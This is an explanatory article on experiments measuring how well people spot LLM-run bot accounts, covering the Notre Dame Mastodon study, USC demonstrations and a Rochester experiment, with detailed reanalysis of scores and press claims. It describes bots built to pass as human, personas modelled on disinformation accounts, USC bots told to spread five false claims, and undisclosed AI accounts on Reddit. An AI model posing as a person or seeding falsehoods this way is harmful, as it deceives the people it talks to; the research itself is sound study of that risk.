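# Human identification of LLM bot accounts in experimental social networks

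## What these experiments test and how detection is scored

A bot account is a social media account that software operates, wholly or in part. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, a study of how people perceive such accounts, uses much the same definition. An LLM bot account publishes posts written by a large language model (LLM), a program such as GPT-4, Llama or Claude that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. The account's operator usually also supplies a persona, which is a written description of a character (age, job, temperament, opinions) for the model to play. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) wrote ten personas for *LLMs Among Us*, including a 35-year-old freelance journalist who likes jokes about influencers and cares about punctuation.

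A few experiments have placed LLM bot accounts among human participants on a private or simulated social network and then asked the participants which accounts were bots. The public usually sees the results as a single percentage, such as the 42% accuracy that Radivojevic and colleagues reported. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the accounts were bots and what form the participants' answers took.

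### Why researchers build their own platforms

A detection test needs bots that hide that they are bots, which the large platforms forbid. X's *Developer Agreement* prohibits bots that impersonate humans or hide their identity, and it requires an "Automated" label on the profile and a line in the bio naming the operator. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also require developers to get written approval before running any AI reply bot. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) prohibits manufactured identities used to deceive. Reddit began putting an [App] label on the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy provides for removing whole networks of fake accounts.

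In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) justify using a purpose-built platform by writing that all major platforms ban bot accounts. That is too broad, since X and Reddit allow labeled bots. The exception hardly matters for a detection test, though, because the labels would reveal which accounts are bots.

The experimenter also has to know which accounts are bots. On a public platform, nobody outside the company has a list of them, and the company's own list will be incomplete. Detection software is a poor substitute because detectors often disagree about the same accounts, as La Gatta and colleagues note in their review of earlier comparisons. On a private platform, the research team creates every account and keeps a record of which ones are bots.

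Experiments on public platforms also raise the problem of consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran dozens of undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that much of the criticism that followed concerned the lack of informed consent, and that the principal investigator received a warning. The university said the results would not be published, and Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Participants on a private platform, by contrast, sign up for a study, and researchers can tell them that bots are or may be present (forewarning) without revealing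 which accounts are bots. The drawback is that forewarned participants look for bots, which ordinary users may not do.

Several kinds of software can serve as the private platform. Mastodon is free, open-source software for a social network of short posts, similar in use to Twitter. According to its documentation, anyone may join an existing Mastodon website or set up a new one. Each server is independent but can exchange posts with others, forming a larger network. Mastodon appeals to experimenters because whoever runs the server can decide who gets an account and what a profile shows, and can keep the full record of posts. Radivojevic and colleagues used numbered usernames and left out photographs and biographies, so participants could judge an account only by its posts and behaviour. This removes distracting clues, but also evidence that people rely on elsewhere, such as an account's age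 or circle of friends. The experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed ran on DartPost, a platform designed for ethically approved experiments, with posting, liking, following and a page of trending content.

### Three ways of gathering evidence

In a live mixed experiment, people and bots post on the same platform during the test, and people judge accounts they could interact with. Kumar and colleagues ran one such experiment, DartPost, with 80 bot accounts. These bots differed from most others in the field because they chose their actions using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The team recruited 225 people, asked them to spend at least 30 minutes a day on the platform for five days, and collected their reports of suspected bots at the end of each day. La Gatta and colleagues later analysed the data.

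A live mixed experiment can show whether several days of exposure, or directly questioning a suspicious account, helps people identify bots. Because researchers know which accounts are bots, they can count wrongly accused humans as well as missed bots. The design is demanding, however. In the DartPost study, only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, and 32 did so daily. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods of experimenting on social media, lists further limits of such artificial environments: participants know they are in an experiment, the social context is thin, and the system is smaller than a real platform. The experimenter also chooses the prevalence, meaning the share of the judged accounts or posts that are bots.

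In a reading-only test, people judge posts, threads or accounts without interacting with them, typically in an online questionnaire. Every participant can receive the same material, recruitment is easier, and there is an explicit answer for every item. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate survey-based experiments high on control and low on ecological validity, which is how closely a study resembles real conditions. A reading-only test cannot show whether a bot would have failed under questioning, or whether anyone would have become suspicious without being asked.

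Observing real platforms is more realistic than either kind of experiment, but researchers usually can't confirm which accounts are bots. Zuckerman (2023), in *Kai Cheng Yang the social bots are coming*, reports on a talk by a researcher who found LLM bot accounts on Twitter by searching for the stock apology ChatGPT gives when it declines a request. This method finds only bots whose operators carelessly let the apology be posted, and the number of more careful operators remains unknown. Observation has also become harder, as the detection tool Botometer stopped working after Twitter raised the price of access to its data in 2023.

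Unusually, the researchers in the Zurich case knew which accounts were theirs, but they did not ask anyone to judge them. They wrote in their draft paper, as quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". If accurate, this is evidence that undisclosed bots can take part in a busy forum without public accusation, which no private platform can establish. It does not give a detection rate, because a user who suspected a bot and scrolled on would have left no record of it.

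### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a participant judges ten accounts, of which four are bots. The numbers are invented.

| Accounts | True nature | Participant's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Bot | Bot | Hit |
| 3 and 4 | Bot | Human | Miss |
| 5 | Human | Bot | False alarm |
| 6 to 10 | Human | Human | Correct |

Prevalence here is 40%. The hit rate, which papers often call recall, is the share of bots that the participant calls bots (two of four, or 50%). The false-alarm rate is the share of humans wrongly called bots (one of six, or 17%). Precision is the share of accounts called bots that are bots (two of three, or 67%). Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right (seven of ten, or 70%).

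An accuracy of 70% is only 10 percentage points higher than the 60% a participant would score by calling all ten accounts human without reading any posts.

Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

The participant in the table has an F1 score of 57%. Someone who called every account a bot would have a hit rate of 100%, a precision of 40% and the same F1 score. F1 does not count correctly identified humans, so calling every account a bot can still score well when bots are common. La Gatta and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.454 for men and 0.435 for women on a platform with 80 bots among 305 accounts. If those scores cover all the accounts, a participant who reported everybody would have scored only slightly lower, at 0.42.

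F1 also changes with the prevalence of bots. If the invented example had 54 more humans, making four bots among 64 accounts, and the participant's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, there would be ten false alarms instead of one. Precision would fall from 67% to 17% and F1 from 57% to 25%, while accuracy would rise to 81%. Because these scores change even when the participant's skill does not, a score from an experiment with a high share of bots does not carry over directly to a real platform.

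### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates two things that accuracy combines. Sensitivity (d') measures how well a person tells bot accounts from human ones, and response bias is how readily the person says "bot".

One can picture it as follows. Each account leaves the participant with an impression of being more or less bot-like. Bots leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so the participant has to set a threshold and calls everything above it a bot. In the standard model d' is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

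d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 17% becomes about −0.97. The participant in the table therefore has a d' of 0.97 and a criterion of 0.48. A d' of zero means that the person cannot tell bots from humans at all. A positive criterion indicates reluctance to say "bot", and the person then misses a larger share of the bots than the share of humans he or she accuses. (Ten accounts are far too few for a reliable estimate; the figures only illustrate the calculation.)

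A second, more suspicious participant might catch 83% of bots but also accuse 50% of humans. Her d' is the same 0.97 and her criterion is −0.48. She is no better at telling bots from people, though her hit rate is much higher, and at 40% prevalence her accuracy would be 63% rather than 70%. A hit rate is therefore nearly uninformative about skill without the false-alarm rate. Forewarning or a reward for each bot found may shift a participant's threshold for calling an account a bot. Politics may shift it too. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that people may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by labelling them bots.

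### The tick-list format

Radivojevic and colleagues gave participants a list containing a random half of the bot accounts and half of the human accounts, and asked them to tick all those they believed to be bots. This tick-list format differs from asking for a verdict on each account in turn, because every account left unticked counts as "judged human".

A participant may leave a box empty because she thought the account was human, was unsure, had never read the account's posts, or wanted to finish the survey. If the account is a bot, all of these count as misses. A participant who ticks only five names on a list with 15 bots cannot exceed a hit rate of 33%, even if all five are bots. Radivojevic and colleagues observe that most of their participants selected only a few accounts.

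Another invented case shows how large the effect could be. A list holds 12 bots and 12 humans, and a participant has read the posts of only half of each. Among those, she correctly ticks four of six bots and wrongly ticks one of six humans, for a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Scored over the whole list, the same five ticks give a hit rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. Her d' drops from 1.40 to 0.95 and her criterion rises from 0.27 to 0.91, so she appears both less perceptive and more trusting than she was. Precision stays at 80% because it depends only on the accounts she ticked. A tick-list is therefore likely to produce a low hit rate and fairly good precision even when people judge the accounts they have read reasonably well.

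How far this distorts a study depends on how many accounts the participants passed over, which cannot be determined from the ticks alone. The daily reports in the DartPost study have the same problem on a larger scale, since few participants can have looked closely at all 305 accounts.

### Bot detection before LLMs

People struggled to identify bots even before LLMs wrote the posts. In *Duped by Bots*, Kenny and colleagues (2022) showed lay participants 50 Twitter profiles and asked whether each was a human or a social bot. Average sensitivity was modest, and the criterion favoured the answer "human", so participants mistook bots for humans more often than the reverse. (The abstract's closing lines describe the opposite bias, which does not fit the reported criterion.) In exploratory analyses, sensitivity was greater among people with stronger analytical reasoning, those judging profiles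 with opposing political views and, less expectedly, those who reported less experience of social media. The researchers had no confirmed labels and estimated each profile's probability of being a bot from the agreement of two machine-learning models, so some of the participants' apparent errors may have been the models' errors. However, Kats and Sharif also found that 297 users of seven social networks struggled to classify accounts correctly. In a follow-up study, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, Kenny and colleagues (2023) found that informative aids improved detection but a warning alone did not.

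## The Notre Dame Mastodon experiment and its 42% accuracy figure

The 42% figure comes from an experiment at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Radivojevic and colleagues posted *LLMs Among Us* as a preprint on 8 February 2024 and published it that May, with the figure unchanged, in the proceedings of a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Press reports usually stated it as an error rate, saying that people were wrong about AI bots 58% of the time.

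### The bots and the people playing alongside them

The team set up 30 bot accounts on its own Mastodon server by writing ten personas and running each on three models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2. The Llama version had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Radivojevic and colleagues put GPT-4 at more than a trillion. All three models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

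Most of the personas are based on accounts that had played a part in politics. The middle-aged family man and baseball fan from Philadelphia is based on "Melvin Redick", an invented American whom Russian operators used to spread messages against Hillary Clinton in 2016. Another persona, a seven-year-old girl in Syria who writes about air strikes and hunger in Aleppo, is based on Bana al-Abed's Twitter account, which her mother managed. A third is based on a fake account that promoted Kazakhstan's president to young voters in 2022. The team added personality traits from the Myers-Briggs types and the "big five" (OCEAN). It instructed the bots to comment on world events in fewer than 280 characters and to connect those events to everyday life with simple examples.

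The human participants were Notre Dame students. Each received login details and a randomly assigned persona to post as, worded exactly like the prompt the team had given to a bot. A student could have been assigned the Syrian girl persona for the four days.

The bots and the human participants both improvised from the same short character descriptions. On ordinary social media, a person's posts reflect a real job, a real home town and opinions formed over years, and a reader can notice when these are missing. In the experiment, a hollow-sounding post about a baseball-loving father in Philadelphia might have come from Llama 2 or from a computer science student who had never been there. This design has the advantage of keeping differences in subject and opinion from giving the bots away, but it probably also made the humans harder to tell from the bots than they would have been in their own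 voices.

### Three rounds of news threads

The experiment ran in three rounds of four days. Twice a day the team posted an item on global politics taken from the X accounts of news organisations, producing 24 threads in total. The team used the Media Bias Chart, which ranks news outlets by political leaning, to choose accounts ranging from the far left to the far right. Students had to reply within two hours and were then expected to respond to other people's replies with counterpoints, questions or further information.

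All 30 bots replied to every opening item during the same two hours. In the first round, the team had only 25% of the bots continue for another four hours. It cut this share to 10% and the extra time to one hour in the second round, then cut the share to 5% in the third.

These percentages are the share of bots that posted again, while the number of bots stayed at 30 accounts throughout. The paper's reasoning makes the two easy to confuse. Radivojevic and colleagues took the 25% from a finding about activity, a survey in which a quarter of American Twitter users wrote 97% of the tweets. For the reduction to 10%, they cite the need to keep the density of replies consistent and a simulation about prevalence, in which bots swayed public opinion when they made up only 5 to 10% of the participants in a discussion. In the Notre Dame threads, bots were the large majority of participants, whatever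 share of them posted again.

The cuts also limited what students could learn by interacting. Five per cent of 30 bots is one or two accounts, so a student who questioned a bot in the third round would usually have received no answer. Even in the first round, three in four bots did not join the follow-up discussion of a given item. Persistent questioning might have exposed the bots' lack of memory of earlier conversations, but few exchanges can have lasted long enough. The main evidence about each bot was therefore its eight opening replies, each shorter than 280 characters. The study counts as a live mixed experiment because people and bots did post together, but students must have based most of their judgments on reading posts rather than interacting with the accounts.

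At the end of each round, the students filled in the tick-list of half the accounts. They knew that both bots and humans were present, but not in what proportion. They could log in and reread the threads while they answered, so poor memory does not explain why they missed bots. The form also asked for their reasons, gender, academic level and major.

### The published results

The students correctly identified accounts as bot or human 42% of the time. Radivojevic and colleagues also report a "false negative rate" of 55%, where a false negative is a bot that a participant took for a human. Every participant found at least one bot.

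| Model | Hit rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.77% | 67.76% | 60.27% | 34.09% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 24.72% | 69.53% | 61.11% | 36.47% |
| Claude 2 | 20.55% | 65.48% | 59.27% | 31.28% |

These numbers seem inconsistent at first. Accuracy is about 60% for each model but 42% for all of them combined, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. The hit rates are between 20% and 25%, which means participants missed 75% to 80% of the bots, yet the stated false negative rate is 55%.

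Radivojevic and colleagues attribute the high accuracy in the table to including only bot accounts, because human accounts have no model. This cannot be right, because without humans in the calculation, nobody could have mistaken a human for a bot, and precision would have been 100%. The table must compare each model's ten bots with all of the humans.

### Reconstructing the counts

The tick counts below are reconstructed from these percentages, assuming that the team pooled all 36 survey forms. They are not taken from the paper.

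Each model had ten bots in every round, so 36 forms give 360 judgments per model. GPT-4's hit rate of 22.77% then corresponds to 82 bots caught. If those 82 were 67.76% of all the ticks in the comparison, there were 121 ticks, including 39 on humans. The same steps give 89 hits for Llama 2 and 74 for Claude 2, each again with 39 ticks on humans, as one would expect if all three comparisons used the same human accounts. The accuracy figures then imply 438 judgments about humans, close to the 432 that 12 people in each round would give. These counts reproduce 11 of the 12 numbers in the table to two decimals (cut off, not rounded). The exception is the accuracy for Llama 2, which comes to 61.15% instead of 61.11%.

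Adding the three models together gives this picture:

| True nature | Ticked as a bot | Not ticked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 245 | 835 | 1,080 |
| Human | 39 | 399 | 438 |

Participants correctly ticked bots 245 times and correctly left humans unticked 399 times, so 42.4% of the 1,518 judgments were right. The published scores for women and men also average 42.4% when weighted by the number of forms from each group, 21 from women and 15 from men.

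The 835 missed bots are 55.0% of all judgments, which matches the reported "false negative rate" if Radivojevic and colleagues divided the misses by all judgments of both bots and humans. The usual definition divides by the number of bots, which would give 77%. Dividing by all judgments would also explain why the 42% accuracy and the 55% add up to nearly 100%. The remaining 2.6% are humans wrongly judged to be bots.

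The overall accuracy of 42% is also consistent with the 60% accuracy in the comparison for a single model. Both figures are calculated from the same ticks, but bots account for 71% of the judgments overall and 45% in the single-model comparison. Participants were good at leaving humans unticked and poor at ticking bots, so their accuracy falls as the share of bots rises.

### Weak detection and a high threshold

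The reconstructed counts show that the students did better than chance, even though 42% accuracy is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. They ticked 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans. Of the 284 ticks, 86% were on bots, compared with the 71% expected from random ticking. The average bot account received 2.7 ticks in its round, and the average human account received 1.1.

In the terms of signal detection theory, d' is about 0.6 and the criterion about 1.05. A d' of 0.6 is weak. In the standard model, a person with that sensitivity who saw one bot and one human side by side would pick out the bot about two times in three. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of humans correctly left alone, tells much the same story. It is 50% for anyone who guesses, however many bots there are, and here it is 57%. (Pooling the answers of people who tick freely and people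 who tick sparingly usually lowers d' a little, so the typical student may have been slightly better than this.)

The criterion indicates that the students were strongly reluctant to call an account a bot, which accounts for most of the low 42% score. Someone who called every account a bot would have been right 71% of the time. Someone with the students' sensitivity who knew the proportion of bots and set the best possible threshold would have been right about 72% of the time. On this platform, careful reading could therefore improve accuracy by about one percentage point over calling every account a bot.

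The students ticked about eight accounts per form on average, though some ticked many more. They had understandable reasons for ticking few. Nobody had told them that seven in ten accounts were bots, and a student who assumed that bots were a minority would have been right to want strong evidence before ticking an account. The students also knew from their own role-playing that the humans were acting as invented characters, which could explain stilted posts. Some of the unticked accounts may be ones that the student never read.

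### Accounts that were not on the list

The published hit rates also conflict with the description of the forms. Radivojevic and colleagues write that each form listed half of the accounts, which would make five bots per model and 180 judgments per model over 36 forms. The published rate for Llama 2 is 24.72%, but 44 hits out of 180 would be 24.44% and 45 would be 25.00%. The published rates fit only when the calculation includes all ten bots of each model.

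There are two likely explanations. The forms may in fact have listed every account, in which case the numbers above stand. Or they listed half, as described, and the analysis counted every account that a participant never saw on the list as one that she had judged human. She would then have been marked wrong for each missing bot, and even a perfect judge could not have scored more than 64%. The second explanation changes the results considerably once one leaves the unlisted accounts out:

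| Measure | If the forms listed every account | If they listed half, counting only listed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 23% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 18% |
| Precision | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 42% | 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 64% |
| d' | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Criterion | 1.05 | 0.52 |

By coincidence, the share of bots missed in the right-hand column is also 55%, so the published false negative rate does not show which column is correct. The published accuracy of 42% does not fit the right-hand column, so if the forms did list only half of the accounts, that figure is about 14 percentage points too low. Radivojevic and colleagues said they would release the survey responses and whether each account was a human or a bot, and those data would show which column is correct.

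By either column, the students had some limited ability to tell bots from humans and accused too few accounts. The columns differ in how severe the failure was, and a hit rate of 45% would be much less alarming than 23%.

### Differences between models and between students

Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made no significant difference because F1 scores differed by at most 5.2 percentage points between models, but they do not report a statistical test. A rough calculation also finds no significant difference. Students correctly marked Llama 2 bots 89 times and Claude 2 bots 74 times, a difference of 4.2 points in hit rate. If all judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +10 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because each student made dozens of judgments. The data are compatible with equally convincing models, and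 also with a real difference of ten points, which a study of this size would probably miss. F1 varied far more between personas, from 13% to 59%.

The differences between groups of students are small too.

| Group | Survey forms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21 | 43.14% |
| Men | 15 | 41.41% |
| Undergraduates | 31 | 43.16% |
| Graduate students | 5 | 37.96% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 26 | 41.08% |
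| Humanities and social sciences | 10 | 45.66% |

A round had about 42 accounts, so each account a participant classifies correctly adds about 2.4 points to their accuracy. The gap between women and men is therefore smaller than one account per form, and the two larger gaps amount to about two accounts. Only five forms came from graduate students, too few to draw a conclusion about them.

These scores are also not a reliable ranking of skill. Because most accounts were bots, marking one more account as a bot, even at random, was more likely to raise a participant's accuracy than to lower it. The humanities and social science students may have been better at spotting bots than the engineers, or just more willing to mark accounts as bots. Separate hit rates and false-alarm rates for each group would show which, but Radivojevic and colleagues give only the combined success rate.

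### How far the sample reaches

The 36 forms came from 26 people. The team allowed students to take part in up to two rounds, and nobody in the third round had taken part before, so about ten people must have been in both of the first two. Those ten would have made up most or all of the second round. They had already spent four days among the same ten personas, which might have made them better at spotting bots, although the team shuffled models and account numbers between the rounds so that participants could not simply carry over their earlier suspicions. The published scores combine all three rounds, so they don't show whether experience helped.

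Combining the rounds also hides the effect of the bots' activity. A bot that posts often might give itself away more than one that posts a single comment. The design varied the activity level from 25% down to 5%, but the participants and the length of the follow-up period changed too. The team didn't publish a comparison between rounds, and with about a dozen people in each, it would have been unreliable anyway.

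All of the participants were students at one American university, and 22 of the 36 forms came from computer science and engineering. Students of technical subjects scored slightly lower than the rest, but the difference is too small to show whether the public, who may know less about language models, would do better or worse. The sample included no older people, no heavy users of political social media and no one uninterested in AI.

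In their conclusion, Radivojevic and colleagues propose that later experiments give bots memory, use equal numbers of bots and humans, and have human participants act according to their own characters. The last change seems the most important for applying the results outside the laboratory. The 9% false-alarm rate measures how often students accused other students who were working from a bot's prompt. The experiment cannot show whether accusations against people who write as themselves would be rarer, or more common, perhaps because real opinions provoke more suspicion than assigned ones.

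### From 42% right to "58% wrong"

The University of Notre Dame announced the study on 27 February 2024. Its release, *AI Among Us*, states that participants were wrong 58% of the time, which follows from the 42% accuracy figure. The release does not mention that most of the accounts were bots or that participants answered by ticking names. Without that information, readers will naturally compare the 58% error rate with the 50% expected from a coin toss and conclude that people are worse than chance at spotting bots.

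Paul Brenner, the study's senior author, encouraged this reading when he told the university's press office that "less than half of their predictions were right". That is correct if accounts left blank count as predictions, but when participants picked out an account as a bot, they were right about six times in seven. He added that bots are likely to succeed in spreading misinformation because people cannot detect them. This is conjecture, since the experiment did not measure belief in false claims or changes of opinion.

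The University of Notre Dame's release also wrongly states that each round used a different model. According to the paper, all three models ran in every round. The forms drew on accounts from all three, and the team calculated each model's score for each round before combining them. If GPT-4 had run only in the first round and Claude 2 only in the third, any difference between their scores could have come from different students or from the cut in follow-up activity.

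Brenner said in the same release that the team had expected Llama 2 to be weaker because it is smaller, but that it was fairly indistinguishable from the other models in short social media exchanges. That is a fair summary, though participants identified Llama 2 bots slightly more often than the other two.

Other organisations changed the finding when they reported it. The World Economic Forum's short video *Social media users struggle to spot AI bots during political debates* describes people picking out the bots after 12 days of debate, which is the combined length of the three rounds. No student took part for more than eight days, and each filled in a form after every four. The OECD's *AI Bots Deceive Social Media Users in Political Discourse, Study Finds* (2024), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes participants as "misidentifying bots 58% of the time". The 58% is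 the share of all judgments that were wrong. The published figures imply that participants misidentified 77% of the bots, or about 55% if only listed accounts count. The entry, which carries a notice that AI generated its text, also classifies the experiment as an incident that has already caused harm, although it took place on a private server among students who knew that bots were present.

Another mistake is to report the share of wrong judgments as a share of participants. In *AI bots are not recognized by 58 percent*, the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama first writes correctly that participants misjudged their counterparts in 58% of cases, but later writes, in a list of questions and answers, that 58% of participants could not distinguish bots from humans. The study contains no such count, and every participant identified at least one bot.

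The research group has summarised the result more strongly than the data allow. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, a later survey that reused posts from the experiment, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) write that human users were unable to identify LLM bots correctly while taking part in discussions. Brenner later made a similar claim in *Social media platforms aren't doing enough to stop harmful AI bots*, a University of Notre Dame release about how platforms enforce their rules. He calls for American legislation that would require platforms to identify bot accounts, because "we know people can't differentiate the two by themselves". The case for labels holds without so absolute a claim, since on either reading of the tick-list, the students left more than half of the bots unmarked after four days on a platform where they knew bots were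 posting, and they marked some of their fellow students as bots.

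## Short experiments at Southern California and Rochester

The Notre Dame students could rarely question a bot because most of the bots posted only once in a thread. In March and April 2024, a team at the University of Southern California (USC) held demonstrations with bots that replied. Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) report in *Sleeper Social Bots* that college students failed to identify the bots.

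Participants in a much larger experiment at the University of Rochester later that year were asked about bots only in passing, but their answers are easier to interpret than those from USC because one group met no bots.

### The USC demonstrations

The bots posted on a private Mastodon server and ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts long inputs. Each had a persona of about 100 words. A bot first fetched roughly the last 30 posts and any notifications, and handled the notifications first. In a separate "think" step, it reviewed its earlier conversations, using a memory that the Notre Dame bots lacked, and planned what to write. It then posted, replied, liked a post or followed someone, or went back to reading if it had nothing to add.

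The topic was Proposition 86, an invented California ballot measure that would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and tie every account to personal identification. The team first let the bots discuss it among themselves. In the group sessions that followed, participants typically spent 20 minutes on the server with five bots and five facilitators from the research team.

The bots responded well to arguments they could not have been prepared for. When a facilitator said that a bar can check someone's ID without tracking what they drink, a bot called Diego replied that a bar keeps no record of the check, whereas the measure would create permanent records. A facilitator takes part in every exchange that Doshi and colleagues reproduce, and the facilitators presumably knew which accounts were bots. The exchanges are therefore good evidence of what GPT-4 Turbo could write in 2024,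 but little evidence of how the students judged it.

### What "failed to identify" can support

Doshi and colleagues describe their sample as small but do not report how many students took part. They also do not report whether they warned the students that bots might be present, how the survey asked about bots or how many answers were right.

The evidence on detection in these experiments is that students showed no awareness of the bots in their remarks during the sessions or in their survey answers, and that those who tried to pick out the bots afterwards were "largely incorrect".

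If the students had no warning, the first observation is the more interesting one, since social media users don't usually get a warning either. It is still weak evidence, because a student may have had doubts without mentioning them.

The second observation is hard to interpret because fewer than half of the accounts were bots, so random guesses would also have been mostly wrong. Suppose that ten students (an invented number) joined the five bots and five facilitators. Each student would have seen 19 other accounts, 14 of them human, so 74% of random accusations would have been wrong. A student whose accusations were right 40% of the time would have been wrong more often than right but still clearly better than chance.

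The demonstrations therefore support the modest claim that GPT-4 Turbo bots could take part in a short live discussion and that the students who met them mostly did not identify them. They provide no hit rate or false-alarm rate to compare with the Notre Dame results. They also do not justify the general conclusion of Doshi and colleagues that college students are "ill-equipped" to recognise bots. The claim that the bots spread disinformation persuasively has even less support, because the paper contains no measurements of students' beliefs before and after the discussion.

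The bots also benefited from having to discuss only one topic for 20 minutes. They kept steering every conversation back to Proposition 86, which the researchers found a bit robotic when they read the posts afterwards. A person asked to discuss a ballot measure for that long may do much the same, but an account with only one subject would stand out over several weeks. The bots also handled a sudden change of language unnaturally, so a student who switched to Spanish mid-conversation might have exposed one.

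### Bots on one side, facilitators on the other

All five bots opposed Proposition 86, and all five facilitators supported it. The team had told the bots to include five false claims in their posts, including one that the measure would give school administrators access to some students' social media activity. The facilitators posted only true statements. This let the team trace where false claims came from, but it makes the sessions unsuitable as a test of detection.

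A student who noticed several accounts repeating the same privacy objections could have found all the bots without judging how any of them wrote. Another student might have mistaken the supporters for the organised campaign, accusing five humans and missing every bot. Students' views of the measure could also have influenced which side they suspected, since people sometimes dismiss opponents as bots. Even with a full record of the students' answers, researchers could not tell whether students had recognised machine-written text or reacted to the opinion it expressed. Putting bots and facilitators on both sides would have avoided this problem.

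The falsehoods themselves did little to identify the bots. One was that the measure would end anonymity on social media. The measure required personal identification for every account, so a well-informed human opponent could easily have made the same argument.

### The Rochester experiment

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, wanted to know whether a bot could correct false political beliefs. They ran their experiment between October and December 2024, before and after the US presidential election, with 1,265 people in live sessions of 10 to 28. (Their table of participants' ages adds up to 1,324, a difference they do not explain.)

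Each session had three rounds, and each round dealt with one factual claim about immigration, inflation, fuel or population. Two of the three claims were false. A round had three stages:

1. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim and wrote down their reasons.
2. They read three replies to the same claim and rated it again. In the control group, all three replies came from other participants. In the treatment group, two came from other participants and one from a bot.
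3. They saw six replies, including the three from the previous stage, and chose three of the writers to follow.

The bot used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant in the treatment group had a separate bot, which always argued for the correct answer. Software first predicted which news sources and style of argument would appeal to that participant, then searched more than 70,000 news articles for relevant facts. The model used these facts to write a reply of up to four sentences, in the first person as "an informed citizen". The bot appeared under a player number, as the human participants did.

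Participants could not hold a conversation with the bot, so the experiment resembles a reading-only test in this respect. Both groups learned in advance that they might interact with an LLM bot. In a questionnaire at the end, participants were asked whether at any point they had felt they "were interacting with bots instead of real participants".

| Answer | Treatment group (one bot each) | Control group (no bots) |
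|---|---|---|
| Yes | 51% | 22% |
| Maybe | 23% | 31% |
| No | 26% | 47% |

In both groups, the share answering "yes" differed by no more than about one percentage point between the sessions before the election and those after it.

### Why a group without bots matters

In the control group, 22% also answered "yes", although they had read only replies from other participants. If the same share of the treatment group would have answered "yes" anyway, about two in five of that group's "yes" answers had nothing to do with the bot, and the 51% is too high as a detection rate.

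The control group received the same warning and the same question as the other group, so neither the warning nor the question can explain the difference between the two groups. The groups differed somewhat in education and strength of party attachment, but hardly enough to produce a gap this large.

The Notre Dame experiment had no such comparison, so it can't show how many accounts the students would have ticked on a server without bots, or how much of their suspicion came from the warning alone.

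### What the 29-point difference shows

The presence of a bot raised the share of "yes" answers by 29 percentage points, so a substantial minority noticed something about the bot. If the two groups were about equal in size and people answered independently, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24 to 34 points.

The size of this minority depends on what one assumes about the people who would have answered "yes" anyway. If they were as likely as anyone else to notice the bot, about 37% of the treatment group noticed something (29% divided by the 78% who would not otherwise have answered "yes"). Most of the group would then have noticed nothing, even though the bot took part in all three rounds.

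One can also treat each session as a single item to classify, where "yes" means "a bot was present". The hit rate is then 51% and the false-alarm rate 22%, for a d' of 0.80. Counting "maybe" as "yes" lowers d' to 0.57. These values happen to be close to the two estimates for Notre Dame, but the tasks differed because the Rochester participants only had to decide whether they had met a bot.

The difference does not show that people knew which reply came from the bot, because nobody asked them to identify it. Someone in the treatment group may have overlooked the bot's reply, mistaken a stiffly worded human for a machine and answered "yes", which the researchers would have counted as awareness of the bot. Such mistakes must have happened in the control group, where any reply a participant suspected had come from a human.

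It is also unclear how participants recognized the bot. Some of the sample replies that Proma and colleagues publish are oddly formal, such as one that begins "I can confidently say that the information regarding gas prices is accurate". Another disputes that only ten states gained population in 2023, when the claim on the screen was that US population trends had never recovered from the pandemic. The format also offered clues, because the bot returned in every round whether or not the participant had followed it, while at least some of the human replies came from new people. A participant could have become suspicious of the bot because it kept returning, without noticing anything about its writing.

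### Following the bot

In the treatment group, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. Proma and colleagues take this as a sign that people valued the bot's guidance.

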